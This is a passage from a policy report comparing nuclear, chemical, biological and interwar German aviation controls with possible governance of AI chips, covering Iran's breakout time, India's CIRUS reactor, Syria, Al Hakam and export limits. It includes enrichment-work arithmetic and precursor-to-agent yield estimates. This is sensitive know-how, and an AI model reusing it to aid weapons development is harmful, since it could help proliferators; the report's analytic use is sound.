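One kilogram of uranium at 90% enrichment can be made in two steps. The first enriches natural uranium to 4% and leaves tails at 0.3%. The second enriches the 4% uranium to 90% and leaves tails at 0.711%, which can be reused as natural uranium. The second step needs 27 kilograms of 4% uranium, which take 143 units of work to produce. Enriching them to 90% takes only 50 more, so 74% of the total work is complete at 4% enrichment. Under the same assumptions, 92% of the work is complete at 20% enrichment and 98% at 60%. An enricher that also strips the second step's tails down to 0.3% will have done about two thirds of the work at 4%, because its second step takes more work.

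A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, usually after its operators rearrange the connections between centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium. Fuhrmann argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that a country able to enrich uranium for reactors doesn't find it much harder to reach weapons grade. Inspectors can check enrichment against a clear limit, but a state that stops just below it has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade.

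### Breakout and the agreement with Iran

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon, which could be months or longer. Negotiators used this measure to set the limits in the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers. US officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two or three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

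For ten years Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in centrifuges (about 203 kilograms of uranium).

The separative-work formula gives a similar estimate. Enriching natural uranium to produce a significant quantity at 90%, which is 27.8 kilograms, takes about 5,360 units of separative work. Starting with the permitted stockpile would save Iran about 940 units, leaving 4,420. If each IR-1 does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 centrifuges do about 4,550 and would finish in a little under twelve months. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and enough low-enriched uranium to begin at the second step. Enriching that uranium to 90% would have taken only about 1,460 units, or two months'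 work.

The extra time allowed for a response. Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants, and if Iran objected to a visit elsewhere, a set procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. United Nations sanctions could return 30 days after a participant formally complained. Even if they ran one after the other, these periods would total 54 days, well within a year but uncomfortably close to the earlier two months.

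The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The agreement broke down because the United States left it in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which took away much of what Iran had gained. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and enriched uranium to 60% from April 2021. In early 2023 a US defence official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. About 42 kilograms, enriched further, would yield one significant quantity, so the stock could have supplied about ten. The last step for one bomb takes about 114 units of enrichment work. The same 5,060 centrifuges that needed nearly a year under the agreement could do this in about nine days, not counting setup time.

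Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and United Nations sanctions returned in late September. In November the agency reported that it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for five months. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but any uranium that survives remains enriched.

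### India's explosion and the suppliers' response

The 90% enrichment line does not protect against the plutonium route. In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor called CIRUS, which ran on natural uranium. The United States sold India ten tons of heavy water, which slows the neutrons in such a reactor. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but Canada secured no right to inspect it.

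As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At full power for 250 days a year, CIRUS could make about 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. India separated plutonium from the fuel in its own reprocessing plant and exploded a device in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2005) explains that India was outside the NPT, which recognised only countries that had tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

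Canada supplied the reactor before India had shown much interest in explosives, but India had capable scientists and built the reprocessing plant itself. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2006) therefore goes too far in calling Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". Of the five premises, Separation and Warning failed. The promise did not define a peaceful explosion, and without inspections Canada had no regular way to notice what was happening to the plutonium.

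Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India in 1976. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, so that a buyer could not go to a less demanding seller. As Miller describes, a 1978 US law restricted nuclear exports to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those built without American help. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992. If Canada had imposed this condition in 1955, India would have had to open CIRUS and the reprocessing plant to inspectors.

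India lost decades of nuclear trade, but suppliers eventually lifted the penalty even though it had built nuclear weapons. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactor parts again, partly to strengthen a partner against China, and in 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule. Canada has since made a new uranium deal with India, which Global Security Review's *India and Canada Thaw Frosty Relationship to Push Uranium Deal* treats as an example of suppliers relaxing rules for favoured partners.

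### North Korea

North Korea broke the bargain while it was a party to the treaty. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea then built a larger reactor itself. US intelligence spotted it in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised in 1984 that its design suited plutonium production.

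North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. When inspectors analysed samples, the results did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The accounting had exposed the discrepancy, but Miller reports that by then North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

In 1994 the United States persuaded North Korea to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for power reactors of a type less convenient for making weapons. An international consortium started building one in August 2002. That October US officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, and the consortium stopped construction the following year. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had little nuclear industry that foreign suppliers could shut down, so the threat of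 lost trade did little to deter it.

### Supplying fuel but not the means to make it

A supplier can also sell reactors and fuel while refusing to provide enrichment and reprocessing technology. This is closer to controlling an input than to controlling a use. The buyer gets electricity but lacks the plant needed to make bomb material.

In the 1970s, companies in other countries planned to sell such plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, each time with a civilian justification. Miller finds that US pressure at least partly blocked the sale or strengthened the safeguards in every case. Small nuclear power programmes rarely have a good economic reason to make their own fuel, so a request for such a plant is itself a reason to investigate.

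Some US agreements now include a promise not to make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave this promise in 2009, and Taiwan later did the same. Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that after the deal with Taiwan, a senior State Department official objected to calling this condition the "Gold Standard" because it implied that other agreements fell short. Most US partners have not accepted the condition, and Saudi Arabia has resisted it for years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) includes Saudi Arabia among its three case studies of potential proliferators. It judges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful but sees new reasons to doubt that this will last.

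A country that gives up enrichment depends on others for fuel, and may fear that a supplier will cut it off over an unrelated dispute. Fuel guarantees are meant to address this fear. The IAEA keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply for political reasons, enough to power a large city for about three years. Russia also keeps a reserve. In addition, it supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station and takes the used fuel back. A guarantee removes a good civilian argument for enrichment, but it does not satisfy a government that wants the option of a bomb or refuses on principle to rely on foreigners.

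### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

Political scientists have tried to measure the overall effect, and two of the best-known studies seem to contradict each other. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially when they faced security threats. He argued that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk, because it gives a country skills and creates people who want to use them.

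His earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, reports a similar test. It estimates how quickly countries start weapons programmes after 1950, allowing for factors such as wealth, industry, alliances and military rivalry. Each additional agreement raises the rate by 11%. This estimate is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, though it is significant at both with a different list of weapons programmes. Having a military rival raises the rate by 868%.

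The effect of agreements accumulates over time. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it started its programme. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase at 88%, which is 11% for each of the eight additional agreements. But his model multiplies the effects, so the increase should be about 130%.

Causation may also run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has reason to seek civilian agreements. Fuhrmann himself found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear help. He tried to separate the two effects by estimating both at once, and the link from help to weapons remained. This method needs factors that affect the number of agreements but do not directly affect weapons decisions, and these are hard to find. A study by Brown and Kaplow, included in Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), found a similar risk from the IAEA's own technical aid.

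Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek or get the bomb. He left out research reactors and agreements that never led to a power reactor. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25% for those without. If reactors under construction also count, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51% against 0.20%.

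He then ran nine statistical models with different controls and definitions. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant, and seven were negative. In a model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Only five countries had an energy programme before their weapons programme, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Another 28 had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

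| | Fuhrmann | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as civilian nuclear activity | Any cooperation agreement, including for training or research | A power reactor running or under construction |
| Starting a weapons programme | 11% higher rate for each agreement | No significant effect |
| Getting a bomb | 12% higher rate for each agreement | 4 of 9 programmes with nuclear energy, 3 of 8 without |
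| Main weakness | States that want a bomb may seek more agreements | Very few cases |

The small number of cases limits what Miller's result can prove. His 0.17% comes from 592 observations, each covering one country in one year, so it represents a single weapons programme. He acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power, but points out that most of the estimates are small and negative, whereas the conventional view predicts a large positive effect.

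The success rates also depend on how North Korea is classified. Miller counts it as having no nuclear energy programme because its reactors were secret and were not connected to power lines. Counting it as having one would put the success rate of weapons programmes at 50% for those with nuclear energy and 28.5% for those without, though even this gap is not statistically significant.

Both findings can be true, because much of Fuhrmann's evidence concerns help that falls outside Miller's definition. CIRUS, for example, was a research reactor that gave India plutonium and experience but no electricity. A country with power stations, by contrast, has regular dealings with foreign suppliers and a lot to lose from sanctions. Miller notes that thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. He attributes the low rate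 of proliferation partly to policies that governments adopted because they feared it would be high.

The evidence gives some support to the claim that technical help adds to a country's ability to build a bomb, while inspections and dependence on suppliers can keep it from doing so. It does not show that civilian nuclear technology is safe to share without conditions. Buyers' dependence on suppliers may be weakening. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's work, the United States has less influence over buyers as its share of the nuclear market declines.

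### What carries over to AI chips

People who want an international body for AI often take the IAEA as their model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing power, like uranium, is a material input that regulators can measure. It proposes a register of chips, checks on buyers and caps on the FLOP used in training, but accepts that some of the hardware needed for these measures is not ready.

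The comparison partly holds because inspectors can count chips and a few companies make the best ones. Suppliers can also make sales conditional, as they did with nuclear exports in 1978. Proposals such as "Chips for Peace" would build a similar bargain around access to chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop very large training runs, whoever carries them out, and a FLOP cap can serve that purpose. It is much less suited to letting a country have civilian AI without military AI, because AI has no equivalent of 90% enrichment, the level considered "weapons-grade" for uranium. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, identifies the lack of such a level as a main obstacle to any such bargain. It suggests agreeing in advance on which capabilities are dangerous and restricting development if tests find them.

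A numerical limit on compute would not separate military from civilian AI the way an enrichment limit does for uranium. Weapons need uranium enriched far beyond what a power station uses. With AI, ordinary companies use the most compute, to train the largest commercial models, while Chinese army researchers needed perhaps a few hours on one chip to adapt an existing model into ChatBIT. A cap low enough to stop that would also stop almost every civilian user.

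AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds several objections. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which provides less than 10% of the world's energy. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make good substitutes. Even an old nuclear bomb changes a country's position, whereas the military value of AI increases gradually with its performance.

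The contrast in supply is overstated. Many countries have uranium ore but usually lack the means to enrich it. Enrichment know-how can also spread. Miller cites research showing that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. Nuclear controls have been useful even though some countries get around them.

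The point about gradual value can also support the defenders. A regime that lets one bomb through has largely failed if the first bomb makes most of the difference. But if military AI improves gradually with more and better chips, a supplier that withholds some of the best ones may still limit what the recipient can do. That would limit an advantage, which is a smaller aim than withholding a capability.

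Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could account for chips the way they account for nuclear material, but for weights they would have to monitor access and copying.

Chips also go out of date, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. This helps the supplier because stolen chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, and a recipient that wants to keep up must return for more, as a power station must for fuel. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as software improves, because developers can train equally capable models with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that regulators revise the FLOP threshold regularly. The IAEA has been able to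 keep its threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades because the amount a bomb needs depends mostly on physics.

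## Rules that turn on purpose: chemicals, biology and German aviation

An inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, but measurement can't show what many industrial goods will be used for. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint-pen ink, but it is also one chemical step away from the blistering agent sulphur mustard (mustard gas). A drum of it gives the same test results whichever product the owner plans to make.

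Governments have tried to control dual-use goods such as chemicals, germs and, after the First World War, German aircraft by purpose, making the same item lawful for one use and illegal for another. AI chips are more like these goods than like uranium.

### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. Article II of the convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel.

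Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Intent cannot be inspected directly, so the definition also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which inspectors can check. A factory that holds 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol but sells only enough ink to use 5 would have to explain the other 45.

The criterion also covers chemicals that no official has thought to list. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents. Novichoks were not on the convention's lists, but the criterion already made it illegal to use one to kill someone. Members agreed to list several such chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedules*.

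Governments can still disagree about what counts as a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the convention allows. It took the members until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that spraying such drugs into the air is not legitimate law enforcement. Canada had faced a similar problem when India called its 1974 bomb test peaceful.

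### Schedules and declarations

Vaynman and Volpe write that the chemical industry makes well over 70,000 substances, far too many to watch equally closely. The convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, that governments and inspectors use to decide where to concentrate. The schedules only determine which plants must report and which ones inspectors visit. The OPCW stresses that they do not define chemical weapons.

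According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference, the main criteria for Schedule 1 are that a chemical has little or no peaceful use and a history as a weapon. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and precursors with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large amounts. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists sulphur mustard in Schedule 1 and thiodiglycol in Schedule 2.

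| | Example | A plant must declare | Routine inspections start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulphur mustard | More than 100 grams a year for medicine or research | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 precursors | Thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne a year | More than 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | More than 30 tonnes a year | More than 200 tonnes a year |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | More than 200 tonnes a year | More than 200 tonnes a year |

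The convention also offers members access to trade. Its preamble, in the University of Oslo's copy, includes a wish to "promote free trade in chemicals". Since 2000, the convention has barred members from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, so a government that stays out loses suppliers. This supports the premise of Dependence, but only for countries whose industries need these chemicals.

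### Inspecting an ink factory

Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances, lists many civilian uses for thiodiglycol, including ink, textile dyes, paints, varnishes and special rubbers. An ink factory that used 40 tonnes a year would exceed both thresholds, so its government would report the amount to the OPCW every year, and the factory could expect inspectors at 48 hours' notice.

The inspectors have up to four days to check that the factory is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its figures match its declaration, and that no thiodiglycol has been diverted. They compare purchases with stocks, sales and the amount of thiodiglycol each batch of ink needs. The ink recipe roughly fixes that amount, so a large discrepancy is hard to explain as ordinary business. The inspectors can also take samples and examine the equipment.

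One tonne of thiodiglycol could yield at most about 1.3 tonnes of mustard, based on the relative weights of the two molecules. If 4 tonnes were missing from the factory's accounts, someone could have made at most about 5.2 tonnes of mustard. That would be a serious terrorist threat, but armies have used far more. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with over a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, and a Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. A one-tonne threshold would miss a small workshop but should catch a programme of Iraq's size if the government reports honestly.

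Inspections are too infrequent to catch a quick conversion in progress. Vaynman and Volpe note that many civilian plants could switch to making warfare agents quickly, while a routine inspection may be years away. In the report's notation, D can easily exceed B. The visits mostly deter a company or government from using a declared plant, because inspectors may still notice later from the accounts that material is missing.

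Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections when negotiations on a full ban began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Companies feared for their trade secrets, and armed forces feared that inspectors would see unrelated weapons. Negotiators addressed these fears with "managed access", which lets a site cover sensitive equipment or lock away data while admitting inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe add that chemical companies were used to government inspectors and had relatively few valuable secrets left in a mature industry.

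### The inspection record and Syria

The OPCW has a strong record with weapons that governments admit to owning. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Before the pandemic it also carried out 241 industry inspections a year, 169 of them at plants making unlisted chemicals. Roughly 4,000 such plants were open to inspection, so the average gap between visits was more than twenty years, although the OPCW does not choose sites purely at random.

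No routine industry inspection has publicly exposed a weapons programme. The inspections may deter cheating, or cheats may work at other sites. The convention also covers undeclared sites by letting one member demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had shipped them all out of the country by mid-2014. By then Syrian forces were dropping chlorine from helicopters. Vaynman and Volpe describe chlorine as a Schedule 3 chemical, but it is on none of the schedules. Cities need it to purify water, and only its use as a weapon breaks the convention.

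Sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, killed dozens more people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, and the suspension had little effect on a government fighting for survival with Russian support. In 2025, after that government had fallen, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared.

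Syria shows the limits of declarations, since the inspectors started from a list that the cheating government had written. The main problem after 2017, however, was Response. Investigators had identified the culprit, but the members could not agree on measures severe enough to change its behaviour.

### Biology has the same kind of ban but no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans members from holding germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule is similar to the one for chemicals, but the biological convention has no inspectorate and no compulsory declarations.

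According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

In the 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, and used it to hide a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to enter the plant.

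The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment that seemed excessive for making vaccines, but their hosts gave a peaceful explanation for it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

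### Iraq's animal feed plant

Inspectors with far greater powers had trouble too. Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988, and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin there in bulk. After losing the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to admit United Nations inspectors, who could go almost anywhere. Iraqi officials told them that the plant made animal feed. It had fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes for feed, medicines and pesticides.

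The inspectors visited Al Hakam in 1991 and were suspicious of features such as its isolation and heavy security, but these did not prove it was a weapons plant. They made more progress by asking foreign companies what Iraq had bought. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for microbes, in 1988 alone. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and the inspectors supervised the plant's demolition the next year.

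The Iraqi case tested whether inspectors can identify a biological weapons plant by looking at it, and it took them four years to find out. The decisive evidence was a mismatch between purchases and legitimate needs, similar to the gap an inspector looks for at an ink factory. The case did not test the Biological Weapons Convention's own rules, because Iraq had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991.

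### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected cheating. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, when a review conference settled for a much weaker programme of annual meetings.

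Both American objections had some force. A fermenter used to make vaccine could be making a weapon within a day, and a small culture can be regrown after the operators destroy the rest. So an inspector who finds the permitted quantity of a germ learns little about how much its owner could have next month. Biotechnology companies, unlike chemical companies, also had valuable new discoveries to protect, and they lobbied hard against inspections.

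Vaynman and Volpe use this contrast to explain why chemicals got inspectors and biology did not. Timing explains part of the difference, since the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in 1972 and accepted them for chemicals fifteen years later. But timing cannot explain why biological inspections failed in 2001, when the United States and Russia were both already subject to chemical inspections. The differences between the two industries are a better explanation for that failure.

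### German aircraft with an Allied star

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have a military or naval air force. But it banned the manufacture and import of all aircraft for only six months, and other clauses presupposed that Germany would have civil aviation. The Allies therefore had to decide which aircraft were civil, at a time when almost every aircraft in Germany had been built for the war.

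At first the Allies decided case by case which German aircraft to allow. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German aircraft registration, describes an Allied air commission with 257 staff in Berlin and 91 in other cities. In July 1920 the commission agreed to release 145 former warplanes for civil use. Each carried a star on its fuselage to show that the commission had approved it, and unmarked aircraft of the same type were contraband.

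A mark of approval is less reliable if it can be moved to something else. Vocke reports that some firms cut the stars and stamps out of crashed approved aircraft and fitted them to better ones. Others filed the numbers off engines, or left approved aircraft outside the hangar for the inspectors and hid newer ones next door. By February 1922 the commission had counted 190 aircraft that companies had built or were building in defiance of the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, which were small airliners.

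The commission also applied a rough test of quantity. In 1919 Germany's largest airline had 62 aircraft, which looked like far too many for its few routes. Vocke attributes the surplus partly to old engines that kept breaking down and partly to the German army, which had no aircraft of its own. The army borrowed airliners for courier and observation flights and received regular lists of where they were. Both explanations were true, and a count of aircraft could not distinguish the civilian reason from the military one.

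### The Nine Rules

Germany was slow to comply, and in May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its industrial heartland. Germany then promised to accept whatever definition of a military aircraft the Allies chose, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*. A year later the Allies replaced the ban on building civil aircraft with their Nine Rules.

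The rules defined a military aircraft by its features, whatever its owner intended. Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a New Zealand press report from July 1922, lists most of them. Germany could not build an aircraft that could fly without a pilot, had fittings for weapons, climbed above 4,000 metres, or carried more than a set amount of fuel. Aircraft could not exceed 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres or carry a useful load of more than 600 kilograms. The rules also limited the volume of airships. Factories had to declare themselves, and all aircraft, pilots and student pilots went on a register open to an Allied committee. German regulations in a report held by Utah Digital Newspapers also forbade armour and any military instruction of pilots.

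These features were easier to check than purpose. An inspector could time an aircraft over a measured course or weigh what it carried. Most of the limits also depended on engine power, since a stronger engine lets an aircraft fly faster, climb higher and lift more. The weakness was that passengers and air forces want the same performance. The 600-kilogram limit included the crew and instruments, so two crew members at 80 kilograms each left room for about five passengers, without luggage. The Allies also made the builders scrap the Zeppelin-Staaken E-4/20, a four-engined airliner for up to 18 passengers, because it could have become a bomber.

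German manufacturers complained that no sharp line divided military from civil aircraft. In a 1922 report in Papers Past, the head of their association also argued that the rules held back experiments that would make flying safer. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Allies came to accept part of their case. In March 1924 Germany asked for changes, arguing that aviation had advanced. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that Allied experts had agreed unanimously. According to Hansard's *German aviation restrictions*, the new rules of June 1925 raised the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit to 900 kilograms. The new load limit allowed a plane to carry about nine passengers instead of five, or 50% more bombs by weight.

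In May 1926 the Allies agreed to drop all the restrictions on civil aircraft as part of a wider reconciliation with Germany. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force and promised to keep lists of its factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations. Over six years, no more than 36 members of the army and navy could hold pilots' licences. According to the U.S. State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*, the Allied supervisory committee closed on 1 September. The League never used its right to investigate.

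### What Germany did with the freedom

German companies had found a way around the rules well before 1926. According to Vocke, the government paid them to move production abroad. Junkers built aircraft in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach in Denmark. The Allies could inspect sites in Germany but not these foreign factories. The French air minister had admitted in 1922 that such factories were a "delicate point".

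The German army also trained in secret. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, a military history collection from the Italian Ministry of Defence, the army set up a flying centre at Lipetsk in Russia in 1924, where it tested military aircraft and trained fighter pilots and observers. At home, pilots learned at flying clubs and at the airline Lufthansa, and small units posed as "advertising squadrons" that flew publicity flights. The collection describes these measures as relatively moderate in scale and efficiency, so secret training alone does not explain how Germany later built its air force.

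Lufthansa contributed executives as well as flying hours for pilots. When the Nazi government created an aviation ministry in 1933, Erhard Milch of Lufthansa became its second-in-command. According to the Italian Ministry of Defence's account, another Lufthansa director, Robert Knauss, wrote Milch a plan for an air fleet. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force again, and the other powers protested but took no effective action.

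One of that air force's first bombers was an adapted airliner, the Junkers Ju 52. German crews used it to bomb Spanish towns during the civil war that began in 1936. The Ju 52 flew much faster than 180 kilometres an hour and carried far more than 900 kilograms, so the old rules would have forbidden it. By then they would also have forbidden most modern airliners. The Boeing 247, which entered service in the United States in 1933, cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour with ten passengers. To stay useful, the limits would have had to rise with civil aviation, and each increase would have permitted a better bomber.

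The aviation rules slowed Germany down. Vocke says German aircraft could develop without hindrance only from 1926. But the Allies gave up inspections nine years before Germany announced its air force, so the open rearmament of the 1930s is better evidence about the victors' will to respond than about how well the Nine Rules distinguished civil from military aircraft.

### What made purpose rules enforceable, and how much of it AI has

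These regimes worked best where four conditions held at once. Owners had to declare their sites, so inspectors knew where to look. There were few enough producers to watch. Turning a civil item into a weapon left visible signs, and inspectors had the right to enter sites and look for them.

| | Chemicals | Biology | German aviation, 1922–26 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Yes, above set amounts | Voluntary reports only | Yes, all aircraft factories | No general duty, but large data centres are hard to hide |
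| Few producers | For many listed chemicals | No | In Germany, but firms moved abroad | For the best chips, not for model weights |
| Visible conversion | Often, in stocks and samples | Rarely | In the aircraft, not in the pilots | Not in the chips, sometimes in the data |
| Inspectors with access | Yes, with managed access | None | Yes | None, though data-centre owners control the buildings |

AI is best placed on producers, because the leading chipmakers' sales records could help identify buyers with many more chips than their businesses seem to need, as growth-medium invoices did for biological supplies in Iraq. But it would be harder to establish how many chips a business needs. An ink recipe sets the amount of thiodiglycol required, while an online retailer can nearly always use more computing to test new ranking models or serve results faster. A retailer with a thousand chips could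 therefore be in the same position as the German airline with 62 aircraft.

Quantity is also a weaker guide to risk in AI than in chemical warfare. Iraq needed hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol to fight a war with mustard gas, so an inspector who ignores a few kilograms takes a small risk. ChatBIT, by contrast, may have taken only a few hours on one chip. Model weights are also more like germs than chemicals, since one hidden copy is enough to make any number of others.

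The biggest gap in applying purpose-based rules to chips is in detecting conversion to military use. The American exemption for recommender systems depends on purpose, as the general-purpose criterion does. But a chip switched from ranking shopping results to recognizing targets carries no residue for a laboratory to test, and it does not gain speed that inspectors could measure, as a modified aircraft might. A customer can also delete the program and the training data in seconds.

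Inspectors' access depends partly on bargaining. A supplier could make inspections a condition of renting its chips, as the Allies made them a condition of peace, and managed access might let an inspector check a customer's data without copying its model. But AI companies have more to lose from inspections than chemical companies had in the 1990s, because their industry is young and a rival could profit from a glimpse of how they train their models. In that respect they are closer to the biotechnology companies that opposed the 2001 protocol, and a supplier should expect the same resistance from any customer that can get chips elsewhere.

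## Performance limits on computers and AI chips

The Nine Rules let Germany build aircraft that flew no faster than 170 kilometres an hour. During the Cold War the United States began to control computers in a similar way, and since 2022 it has done the same with AI chips. Officials set a performance threshold and require a licence for exports above it. This is simpler than a purpose rule because officials can check a machine's speed on its specification sheet without having to work out what the buyer intends to do with it.

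A performance limit withholds a military capability only if machines above it can do something for an army that machines below it can't. Buyers must also be unable to exceed the limit by joining permitted machines together, and the limit has to stay meaningful as technology improves.

### A weather computer under guard

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block each other's sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, cite the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War as evidence of CoCom's effect, though central planning must explain some of that. Supercomputers were easy to control because there were only a few, and American companies had made almost all of them. In 1984 the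 United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc as well.

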